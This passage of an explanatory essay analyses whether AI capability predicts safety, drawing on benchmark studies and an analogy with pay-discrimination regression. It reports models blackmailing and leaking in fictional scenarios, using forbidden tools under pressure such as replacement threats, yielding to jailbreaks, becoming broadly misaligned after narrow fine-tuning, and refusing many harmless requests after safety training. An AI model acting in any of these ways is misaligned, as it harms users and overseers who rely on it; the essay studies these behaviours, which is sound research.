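To measure this, the team subtracted the safety rank predicted by capability from each model's actual safety rank, then compared the differences across the seven developers with at least three models. The effect size, ε², is roughly the share of the remaining variation that lies between developers rather than among models from the same developer. Splitting 33 models into seven groups at random would account for about 19% of the variation on average, and ε² corrects for this. The corrected value was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks.

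A forecast can use both pieces of information. It starts from the regression line and adds the average residual of the developer's earlier models. That average should first shrink towards zero, just as a retest score regresses to the mean. If e is the share of variation between developers and m is the number of earlier models, a simple version multiplies the average by:

e / (e + (1 − e)/m)

If a developer's four earlier models averaged 1 SD above the line, the forecast for its next model is 0.84 SDs above the line for jailbreaks and 0.67 SDs above it for blackmail and leaks. With only one earlier model, the multipliers would be 0.57 and 0.34 instead of 0.84 and 0.67.

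In the larger panel, knowing only a model's capability reduces the typical error in forecasting its rank by about 6% for jailbreaks and 1% for blackmail and leaks. Also knowing the developer's record on four earlier models would raise those figures to roughly 32% and 13%, assuming the effect sizes are accurate and the developer hasn't changed its methods.

It would be natural to go further and fit a separate line for each developer, but the panel is too small. These are the rank correlations between capability and safety within each one:

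| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 12 chance of matching perfectly or being exact opposites. Weighted by the number of models, the correlations average −0.14 and +0.26, so a developer's more capable models are not reliably safer or less safe than its others.

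*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights in people's lives, found a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

The differences between developers may not be caused by their safety methods, because companies also build different kinds of model, and a knowledge test can miss abilities that matter to an agent. The comparison is of developers' safety at equal capability. Comparing their capability at equal safety would require the reverse line, which predicts capability from safety, and could lead to a different conclusion.

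### Limits of the audit

The audit's capability score is a particular problem for the partial correlations, because they remove only what that score captures. Suppose true capability has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two safety tests and is the only thing linking them. The tests will then have a correlation of 0.49 with each other, and adjusting for true capability would reduce it to zero. If the available capability score has a correlation of only 0.8 with true capability, its correlation with each test will be 0.56. The partial correlation will then be (0.49 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 0.26, so the tests will seem to share something besides capability even though they don't.

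After adjusting for capability, the team found no significant correlation between any of the safety benchmarks and task success. But the panel had only 18 models, and at that size a correlation needs to be about 0.62 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the team could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The team planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one and describes all of its analyses as exploratory. It ran each test only once per model, and the blackmail scenarios are fictional. It didn't run the task-success test on the newer models, so the audit doesn't show whether the sharp contrast between task success and blackmail holds for them. The safety rankings from the blackmail and leaking halves were only moderately similar, and the combined score had an estimated reliability of 0.70.

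### PropensityBench: choosing a forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* is designed so that a model can't look safe just by being unable to cause harm. Each of its 5,874 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool takes no special skill to use, but the instructions forbid it and explain the consequences of using it.

The safe tool is set to return an error every time. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. Its risk score is the percentage of scenarios in which it ever uses the forbidden tool. Scores for the 12 models ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although almost all of the models identified the tool as forbidden when asked.

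The paper reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, and concludes that capability is largely separate from this kind of safety. That is a strong claim to base on 12 models. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of −0.50 to +0.64, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or fairly strongly positive. Another limitation is that LMArena ratings measure which answers people prefer, which is only part of capability.

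The developer again seems to matter more. Google's three models scored between 68% and 79%, while OpenAI's four scored between 10.5% and 46.1%. After the same sort of correction for chance, differences between developers account for a little over half of the variance in the published scores, though this is a rough figure because there are only five developers. One exception is Qwen, whose 2.5 32B model used the forbidden tool in 22.9% of scenarios, while the smaller but newer Qwen 3 8B used it in 75.2%.

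Small details of the test also had large effects. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's risk score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warning about the tool's consequences stayed the same. Four other models were then safer than o4-mini, up from two.

### Working out what a user wants

Capability predicts some other kinds of good behaviour better than it predicts safety. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out what a user wants from a vague request, which they call task alignment. This has nothing to do with avoiding harm, so the results do not predict safety in the sense used above.

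A simulated user starts with something like "I need something to keep him busy" and reveals more as the model asks questions. The model decides when it knows enough to begin. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 possible tasks from most to least likely. Its alignment score depends on how high it ranks the true task when it decides to begin.

Across 14 models, capability explained 43% of the variance in alignment on professional tasks and 50% on computing tasks. The corresponding correlations, about 0.66 and 0.71, reduce the typical forecasting error by about 25% and 29%. The Fisher interval for the first correlation is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.9. A closer relationship makes sense here because working out what someone means takes skill.

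Dai and colleagues attribute another 39% of the variance on both kinds of task to a component unrelated to capability. Even after they controlled for capability, models that did well at alignment in one setting tended to do well in the others. A result on a similar test would therefore add information to a forecast based on capability, as with AgentHarm and jailbreaks.

On shopping tasks, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on capability when they knew exactly what the user wanted, but their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Because the capability scores were so close, a buyer could learn little from them about which model would understand a vague request.

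## Pay and qualifications: two regression lines, opposite verdicts

Comparing two developers' safety at equal capability can give a different verdict from comparing their capability at equal safety. Economists and statisticians argued over the same problem in the early 1980s, in studies and lawsuits about unequal pay. The usual method, direct regression, predicts pay from recorded qualifications and sex, to see whether women earn less than men with the same record. Reverse regression predicts qualifications from pay and sex, to see whether women are better qualified than men who earn the same. The two answers often conflicted, although we might expect both to be yes if an employer underpays women.

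### One bank, two answers

Conway and Roberts (1983), in *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination*, applied both methods to data on 274 employees of a Chicago bank. They combined six measures of education, experience and age into an index, using the weights from the direct regression. They used the natural logarithm of pay, so small differences are roughly percentages.

*Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) reports that, on average, men's log pay was 0.203 higher than women's and their qualification index was 0.054 higher. The index is in units of log pay, so direct regression subtracts the second figure from the first. That leaves about 0.148, which means men were paid 16% more than women with the same qualifications.

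In the reverse regression, each extra unit of log pay goes with 0.316 extra units of the qualifications index. Men's lead of 0.203 in log pay therefore predicts a lead of 0.064 in the index (0.316 × 0.203). Their actual lead was 0.054, so men were about 0.01 less qualified than women on the same pay. The standard error was 0.02, so this difference could easily be chance. Dividing the difference by 0.316 converts it into a pay gap of only 3%.

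Goldberger noted that reverse regression appealed to employers because it usually gave lower estimates of discrimination, and that they had already used it in court. Kaye (1990) wrote in *Improving Legal Statistics* that Roberts had consulted and testified for the Harris Bank in Chicago but did not explicitly say so in a later chapter that used data from the case.

Other datasets each supported contradictory conclusions. In the 1960 US census, among men with four years of high school, the median income was $5,529 for white men and $3,735 for non-white men. But among men earning $5,000 to $6,000, the median white man had 11.4 years of schooling and the median non-white man had 10.4. The first comparison suggests discrimination against non-white men, while the second suggests that white men needed more schooling to earn the same. Goldberger also cites a study of University of Illinois staff,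 in which men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, but among staff on the same salary, men had published more than women.

### How one group can lead on both comparisons

This happens whenever one group is ahead on both pay and qualifications by similar amounts and the correlation is imperfect. Measure both leads in SDs within a group, and let r be the correlation within each group. Then:

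pay gap at equal qualifications = lead in pay − r × lead in qualifications

qualification gap at equal pay = lead in qualifications − r × lead in pay

Suppose one group leads another by 1 SD in both pay and qualifications, and the correlation r between pay and qualifications is 0.6. On average, its members earn 0.4 SD more than equally qualified people in the other group, but are also 0.4 SD more qualified than people in the other group on the same pay. They therefore look overpaid by the first comparison and underpaid by the second. Both gaps are positive if the lead in pay divided by the lead in qualifications, with each measured in SDs, is between r and 1/r. Those are the slopes of the two regression lines on a scatter plot of pay against qualifications, so the contradiction appears when the slope of the line joining the two groups' averages is between them.

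In *A Regression Paradox for Linear Models*, Bengtsson and Ho (2009) found the same contradiction in a customer survey. They showed that it depends on how far apart the groups are relative to how well one quantity predicts the other. It can occur without sampling error or a mistake in the model.

### Two worlds without discrimination

Either regression can also show a gap when pay doesn't depend on group. Suppose true qualifications average 1 in group A and 0 in group B, with a variance of 1 within each group.

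In world one, pay equals true qualification, but the record of qualifications contains random error with a variance of 1. Within each group, the record has a variance of 2 and a covariance with pay of 1, so the direct line has a slope of 1/2. People in group A with a record of 1 are at their group's average and earn 1 on average. People in group B with the same record are above their group's average, partly because of positive errors, and earn 0.5 on average. The direct line therefore shows a false pay gap of 0.5. The reverse line shows no gap, because everyone who earns 1 has a true qualification of 1, and the errors in their records average zero in both groups.

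In world two, the record measures qualification exactly, but pay includes luck with a variance of 1. People with the same record now earn the same on average in both groups, so the direct line correctly shows no gap. But among people who earn 1, the average qualification is 1 in group A and only 0.5 in group B. The reverse line therefore shows a false gap of 0.5, as if the employer demanded higher qualifications from group A.

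| | Pay gap at equal records | Qualification gap at equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| World one: error in the record | 0.5 | 0 |
| World two: luck in pay | 0 | 0.5 |

The reverse line can also hide real discrimination. If the employer in world two paid everyone in group A an extra 0.5, the direct line would show it. But group A's lead in pay would be 1.5, so the reverse line would show a qualification gap of 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, which still looks like discrimination against group A.

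The correlation between record and pay within each group is 1/√2, or 0.71, in both worlds, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in. We can't use the group averages either. In world one, group A leads by 0.71 SDs on the record and 1 SD on pay. We could see the same figures if the record were exact, group A led by 0.71 SDs in true qualifications, and the employer paid group A an extra 0.5 SDs. Pay would then rise by 0.71 SDs for each SD of qualification, so the lead in qualifications would account for the other 0.5 SDs of the pay gap. If everything follows a normal distribution, the data would be identical in the two cases, even though the employer really is discriminating in the second.

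### Incomplete records and noisy records

Supporters of reverse regression argued that real records resemble world one, because they leave out much of what an employer knows about an employee. Some also doubted that employers add random luck to pay. Goldberger replied that an incomplete record isn't necessarily a noisy one. Suppose an employer also considers interview performance, which the record omits. If men and women with the same record interview equally well on average, the missing information acts like the luck in world two. Direct regression is then right and reverse regression is wrong, even though the employer does nothing at random. Direct regression overstates discrimination against women only if men would still be better qualified, on average, than women with the same record.

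Goldberger found only one model that justified reverse regression when the data include several qualifications. In that model, each qualification is merely a sign of the employee's productivity as the employer judges it, and pay depends only on that productivity and on sex. If the model holds, a separate reverse regression on each qualification should imply the same pay gap.

At the Chicago bank, the six implied gaps in log pay ranged from −1.07 to +1.54. But only 37 of the employees were women, and by a statistical test, chance could explain the disagreement. By the same test, chance could not explain the disagreement in a national survey of 4,542 people. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied Goldberger's approach to salaries at a large university and got 11 estimates that were inconsistent with one another. Passing the test doesn't show that reverse regression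 is right, because if pay contains luck, the implied gaps also agree but are all wrong.

Dempster (1988) concluded in *Employment Discrimination and Statistical Science* that any statistical estimate of discrimination must be adjusted using knowledge from outside the data. For the bank, that would include how managers set salaries and what they knew about each employee.

Conway and Roberts also argued on ethical grounds that people with equal pay ought to have equal qualifications, whatever process produced the data. A similar argument arose over job testing. If a test predicts performance equally well for two groups, applicants with the same score will do equally well on average. But among people who would do the job equally well, those from the lower-scoring group will tend to have lower scores, so a cutoff will exclude more of them. Kaye describes a National Research Council committee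 that proposed adding points to minority applicants' scores for this reason. He was unsure whether this kind of fairness was desirable or even coherent, and reported that another expert panel had found no professional consensus on reverse regression.

### What measurement error does to the two lines

The current guide for US judges, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), includes measurement error among the questions to ask about a regression. If both scores contain errors that are independent of each other and of the true values, the square-root rule given earlier for one noisy test applies to each of them:

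observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Independent errors increase the spread of both sets of scores but don't change the covariance between the two sets. With a reliability of 0.7, the SD of the observed scores is 1/√0.7 times what it would be without error. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two SDs, which gives the formula.

Measurement error weakens a correlation, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities corrects for this. In the audit of agent-safety benchmarks, capability had a rank correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and the safety score had an estimated reliability of 0.70. If the capability score had a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation would be about −0.44/√0.63, or −0.55. The correction would also widen the audit's interval, moving its lower end from −0.85 to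 −1.07, which is impossible for a correlation.

Errors affect slopes differently. The slope for predicting y from x is the covariance divided by the variance of x, so errors in y don't change it on average, but errors in x multiply it by the reliability of x. For the reverse line, drawn on the same graph, it is errors in y that matter:

slope of the direct line = true slope × reliability of x

slope of the reverse line = true slope / reliability of y

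Here any luck in y counts as error. Reliabilities are at most 1, so the true slope is at least as steep as the direct line and at most as steep as the reverse line. The true slope is 1 in both worlds. The direct and reverse slopes are 0.5 and 1 in world one, and 1 and 2 in world two.

The range between the direct and reverse slopes can be too wide to be useful. The direct slope is r² times the reverse slope, so the reverse line is twice as steep at a correlation of 0.71 and 11 times as steep at 0.3. If the regressions use only one qualification and the group with better records really is better qualified, the true pay gap also lies between the two estimates. Hull (2015) notes in *14.662 Recitation 10* that this range is narrower when the groups differ less in true qualifications.

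When there are several qualifications, the true pay gap can lie outside the range between the two regression estimates. In one of Goldberger's numerical examples, the true gap is 1, but direct regression gives 2.33 and reverse regression on the combined index gives 1.27. The bounds on the slope can also fail if the errors are related, as they are for accuracy and honesty scores on MASK.

### When to correct a forecast

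An ordinary forecast of safety is more accurate with the observed slope than with the true slope, which corrects for measurement error. Suppose a capability test has a reliability of 0.7 and an observed correlation with safety of 0.6. For a new model that scores +2 on the same test, the observed slope gives a safety forecast of +1.2. The corrected slope is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, which would give +1.7.

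That is too high because a model that scores +2 would average +1.4 on a retest, and 0.86 × 1.4 is 1.2. The ordinary regression line already allows for this. Using the corrected slope for every model would raise the typical forecasting error from 0.80 to 0.84 SDs.

A correction does help if the new model's capability is measured more accurately than the panel's. Suppose the developer averages six runs of the test, with independent errors, while each model in the panel had only one run. Averaging cuts the error variance from 0.3 to 0.05, so the reliability rises to 0.7/0.75, or 0.93. The right forecast for a six-run average of +2 is 0.86 × 0.93 × 2, or about +1.6.

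Corrections also help compare panels whose tests differed in quality. A correlation of 0.4 from a noisy safety test and one of 0.6 from a reliable test could reflect the same underlying relationship.

### Two developers

The argument about pay also applies to AI developers if we replace qualifications with capability and pay with safety. Suppose developers C and D each have many models, and capability and safety have a correlation of 0.6 within each developer's models. C's and D's models are equally capable on average, but C's are 1 SD safer.

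C's models are 1 SD safer than D's models of equal capability, but 0.6 SDs less capable than D's models of equal safety. C could truthfully advertise that its models are safer than their capability predicts, and D could truthfully reply that C's models are less capable than their safety predicts. The two companies' models have the same average capability, though D's reply makes it sound as if C had sacrificed capability for safety.

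If C led by 1 SD on both scores instead, its models would be 0.4 SDs safer than D's at equal capability and 0.4 SDs more capable at equal safety. A supporter could praise C's models as unusually safe for their capability, while a critic could use the same scores to claim that they were too capable for their level of safety.

Neither comparison shows which company did better safety work. Ren's team advised giving developers credit only for safety beyond what capability predicts, but errors in the capability score can create such a surplus. Suppose that safety rises with true capability in the same way at both companies and that C's models are more capable. As in world one, C's models will seem safer than D's at the same capability score:

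false safety gap = (1 − reliability of the capability score) × true slope × C's true lead in capability

If more capable models tend to be less safe, the slope is negative and C gets undeserved blame instead.

This formula uses the reliability within each company, which can be much lower than the reliability across a whole panel. Suppose the panel's capability scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, so the error variance is 0.1. If each company's scores have half the panel's SD, their variance is 0.25, and the reliability within a company falls to (0.25 − 0.1)/0.25, or 0.6. In the 2026 audit, however, capability was so weakly related to safety that errors in measuring capability probably explain only a small part of the differences between developers.

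Adjusting for capability can also remove credit that a developer deserves. If training a model to follow instructions carefully makes it both safer and more capable, the adjustment subtracts part of the safety benefit. Pay studies have a similar problem. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that people may choose how much education to get partly because of the discrimination they expect, so comparing people with equal education can miss some of the effects of discrimination.

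An evaluator can check for measurement error by repeating the comparison with a more accurate capability score. In world one, averaging four independent records for each person would reduce the false gap from 0.5 to 0.2. If C's apparent safety advantage also shrinks when the capability score is more accurate, measurement error probably caused at least part of it.

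## Whether raising capability changes safety: language comparisons and training experiments

A correlation across models can't show how raising one model's capability would change its safety. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages, which helps separate capability from some other differences between models. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, general accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with giving in to harmful requests and +0.84 with cultural sensitivity. Removing each model's and each language's average shrank these correlations to −0.03 and +0.23.

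### Two kinds of safety in ten languages

The accuracy score comes from 500 questions in Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. The other two scores come from prompts written for ten countries, each in the country's main language.

The attack success rate is the percentage of disguised harmful requests to which a model gives at least partial help. Each country has 450 requests, many about local problems, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. Resistance to attack is the same measure reversed so that higher is safer, and it has a correlation of +0.47 with accuracy.

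The cultural sensitivity rate comes from 100 everyday requests per country. Each contains a small detail that would cause offence or legal trouble there, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. The rate is the percentage of relevant answers in which the model notices the problem. It depends partly on knowledge, so a high correlation with accuracy is unsurprising. Knowledge isn't enough, though, because the models recognised 83% of the problems stated plainly in a short question but only 50% when the problems were hidden in a longer task.

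Average attack success varies much more by model than by language. It ranges from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, but only from 34.5% in English to 57.0% in Arabic. The 100 data points are therefore mostly a comparison of ten models.

### Removing the averages

The adjustment subtracts a model's average and a language's average from each score, then adds back the overall average:

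adjusted score = score − model's average − language's average + overall average

In this invented example, two models take an accuracy test and two safety tests in three languages:

| Model | Language | Accuracy | Safety A | Safety B | Adjusted accuracy | Adjusted A | Adjusted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 85 | 80 | 70 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Strong | 2 | 80 | 71 | 75 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
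| Strong | 3 | 75 | 74 | 80 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Weak | 1 | 61 | 46 | 42 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Weak | 2 | 60 | 49 | 45 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Weak | 3 | 59 | 40 | 48 | +2 | −2 | −1 |

The strong model averages 80 on accuracy, language 1 averages 73, and the overall average is 70. The first adjusted accuracy is therefore 85 − 80 − 73 + 70 = 2. The strong model is 2 points better in language 1 than we would expect from its general ability and the ease of the language.

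Before the adjustment, accuracy has a correlation of 0.97 with test A and 0.88 with test B. Afterwards, the correlations are 0 and −1. On test A, the strong model was safer overall, but unusually high accuracy in a language was not correlated with unusually high safety in that language.

In Test B, each model is less safe in the languages where it is more accurate, but the strong model is so much safer overall that accuracy and safety are positively correlated across all six points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Both correlations are correct. Someone choosing between the two models needs the correlation across all six points, while someone choosing a language for a particular model needs the correlation within that model.

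### What the adjusted correlations leave out

Subtracting a model's average removes every influence that is the same in all its languages, such as its release date or its developer's general effort on safety. Subtracting a language's average removes whatever makes that language easy or hard for every model.

Across the ten language averages, accuracy has a correlation of 0.43 with resistance to attack and 0.59 with cultural sensitivity. Without English, these fall to about 0.05 and 0.10. Models know English best, but over 90% of the safety literature also covers only English, according to a survey cited by Choi and colleagues. The extra safety work, rather than greater accuracy, could therefore explain why models are safer in English.

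The adjustment can't remove influences that vary by both model and language. If one company collected a lot of Korean text and hired Korean safety testers, its model could be unusually accurate and safe in Korean without either causing the other.

It also discards the differences in general ability between models, which most forecasts rely on. The −0.03 measures whether a model that is unusually good at Korean is also unusually safe in Korean, so it is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do in every language.

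Measurement error also matters more after the adjustment. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 86%, a score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, although asking the same questions in every language cancels some of that error. The language averages only range from 84.4 to 89.2, so much of the variation in accuracy that remains after the adjustment could be noise, which would pull the correlations towards zero. Even if we ignore this noise, Fisher's method gives rough 95% intervals for the correlations of −0.19 to 0.25 for resistance to attack and 0.01 to 0.43 for cultural sensitivity.

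Choi and colleagues conclude only that general language ability doesn't fully explain the safety differences. They used one main language per country, so they couldn't separate the effect of the language from the effect of harms and customs particular to that country.

### Three causes of the same correlation

Suppose capability and a safety score have a correlation of 0.6 across a panel. At least three causal structures could produce it.

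In the first case, capability affects safety, for example because a model that understands a rule better may follow it better. In standard scores, safety might equal 0.6 times capability plus 0.8 times influences unrelated to capability.

In the second, a confounder affects both capability and safety, as release date did in the earlier example. Here the confounder could be the developer's effort. If effort had a correlation of 0.775 with each score, it would produce a correlation of about 0.6 between the two scores, since 0.775 × 0.775 is about 0.6.

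In the third case, a model needs capability to do well on the test. The score might be 0.6 times capability plus 0.8 times the model's willingness to behave well, where capability and willingness are unrelated. A more capable model then scores higher without being more willing to behave well.

| Structure | Safety forecast for a model 1 SD more capable | Effect on the score of raising capability by 1 SD | Effect on willingness to behave well |
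|---|---|---|---|
| Capability affects safety | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Effort affects both | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The test demands capability | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the panel and both regression lines look the same in all three cases, so a developer can't use either line to predict what raising capability would do. A buyer who only wants to forecast the score of a new model from the same population can use the first line whatever the cause.

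A developer who treats the slope as the effect of capability on safety has to assume that no confounder remains and that the planned change resembles the differences between the models in the panel. The second assumption can fail because developers can't raise capability directly. They build a larger model, add data or train the model to reason, and each of these can affect safety differently.

A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent, as may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B on AgentHarm. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries. The French model CroissantLLM helped with only 8% of the harmful requests, but 63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 29% were proper refusals. India's Param2-17B helped with 24% of the requests, gave irrelevant or incoherent answers to 73%, and properly refused 3%. Making Param2 more capable would probably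 lower its safety score even if it became no more willing to help, because it would understand more of the requests.

### Larger models from the same family

Comparing different sizes of one model family avoids many of the differences between developers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) does this with two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They have a consistent design and the same kind of training, which makes them especially suitable for this comparison.

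The team trained each model to sort text, for example into spam and ordinary email, and then tried to make it change its answers. The attack success rate counted only examples the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model didn't look insecure just because it made more mistakes.

Among models without safety training, size had no consistent effect on how easy they were to attack. On film reviews, the attack changed almost all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest one's. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

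Results were more regular for Qwen2.5 models that had already had safety training. Larger versions were steadily better at continuing to refuse harmful requests under attack. They also refused more often before any attack, with the refusal rate rising from about 56% of harmful requests for the smallest version to 98% for the largest. Differences in training could also explain these results, because Qwen's developer discloses less about its training and may not have trained every size identically.

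Howe and colleagues then trained the sorting models on examples of the attacks. Within five rounds, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of safety but more total computing power, because each round used more. The larger models started with an advantage on some tasks, and training preserved it without widening it.

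Larger models were better at applying what they had learned when the attack changed slightly, but models of all sizes failed to cope reliably when it changed more. At every size studied, doubling the computing power of both attacker and defender favored the attacker, although by less for larger models.

### Adding reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined three reasoning models. They report that other groups built all three from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The three models therefore have in common whatever Qwen's original developer did.

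They measured accuracy on GPQA, the test of very hard science questions, and asked each model 1,000 harmful questions. The safety score below is the percentage of those questions that did not get a harmful answer. The last two rows show the results after Huang's team gave the reasoning models safety training, using 1,000 examples of either immediate refusals or long reasoning about safety.

| Stage | s1.1: accuracy | s1.1: safety | DeepSeek: accuracy | DeepSeek: safety | LIMO: accuracy | LIMO: safety |
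|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.4 | 83.3 | 40.4 | 83.3 | 40.4 | 83.3 |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 | 39.6 | 55.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 70.5 |
| Then trained on immediate refusals | 35.4 | 99.2 | 40.4 | 93.7 | 34.8 | 98.8 |
| Then trained on long safety reasoning | 51.5 | 69.2 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 69.5 |

Reasoning training raised accuracy and lowered safety in all three cases, and safety fell most in the model whose accuracy rose most. s1.1's average score on three reasoning tests rose from 40.8% to 63.4%.

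Safety training then had the opposite effect. Training on immediate refusals made all three models safer than the original but no more accurate, and two of them ended up less accurate. Training on the long examples usually reduced accuracy less and improved safety less. It lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points, and LIMO's safety also fell by 1 point, a change small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by only about 1 point, or two questions on a 198-question test.

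The experiment doesn't show that reasoning ability itself makes a model harmful. Reasoning training also exposes a model to many examples in which the right response is always to solve the problem, and that could make it less likely to refuse. A useful control would be the same amount of extra training on ordinary answers without long reasoning. Huang and colleagues did the safety training as a separate last stage, and mixing safety examples into the reasoning training might have given a different result.

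Other work suggests that safety training lowers a model's reasoning ability, but that the size of the loss depends on how the training is done. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score caused by safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several methods reduce the tax but still leave a slight loss. One of the studies summarised in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a better trade-off between safety and reasoning when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning.

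Safety training can also make a model much less helpful in ways that an accuracy test, such as a set of maths problems, would miss. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a reasoning model with two safety-trained versions of it. The original refused 1.6% of harmless requests, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

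Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of that data. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the same subject as the training data. They also trained control models for 12 of the datasets, using the same prompts with good answers. The control models hardly changed, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the results.

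The measure of misalignment is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model behaved badly in 20% of its answers before training, the largest possible rise would be 80 percentage points, so a shift of 0.31 would mean a rise of about 25 points. The capability score averages three tests, covering science questions, school maths and following instructions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Shift towards misalignment | Change in capability (points) |
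|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.57 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.31 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.24 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.22 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.22 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.08 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.00 | +0.2 |

Training changed the capability scores of six of the eight models by less than 2 points, but four of those six behaved substantially worse afterward. A forecast based on capability would have stayed almost the same, so it would have missed the worse behavior.

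The capability tests missed some of what went wrong. Qwen3-8B's capability score rose, but the share of its answers that were coherent fell by about 27 points. The misalignment score includes only coherent answers, so for some models it covers a smaller and perhaps unusual set. The model that barely changed may have avoided the effect because the training method adjusted less of its internal structure.

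Smaller experiments also show misalignment spreading beyond the subject of the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned versions of a model on medical, financial and sports data. On prompts about other subjects, the medical and sports versions each gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and the financial version did so 35% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Among the eight models in the table, size and misalignment have a rank correlation of about −0.12. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models fine-tuned on secure code, and found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the size of the effect. When the fine-tuning used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation was 0.90.

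The two studies cover different ranges of model size. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein say their correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion. A trend that appears mainly among very large models would be hard to see in the Domingues study. Chance may matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model twice, and only two of the 12 became misaligned both times, while three others did so once. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset once.

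Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the seven coding runs that led to misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding skill by the last safe checkpoint. Stopping there would have kept most of the skill and avoided the misalignment. Learning to write insecure code therefore didn't immediately make the models broadly misaligned.

Early stopping worked less well with medical advice, where misalignment appeared after about 39% of the progress. Reckless advice is closer to the harmful behaviour that the test measures, so it is harder to learn one without the other.

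### Changing only the safety training

Varying only the safety training is the cleanest way to test whether safety can change while capability stays the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports an experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Older models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it. The new method rewards answers that are both safe and helpful, so a model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

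The team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same design and original training data. Only part of the later training differed, and in that part the old version learned to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

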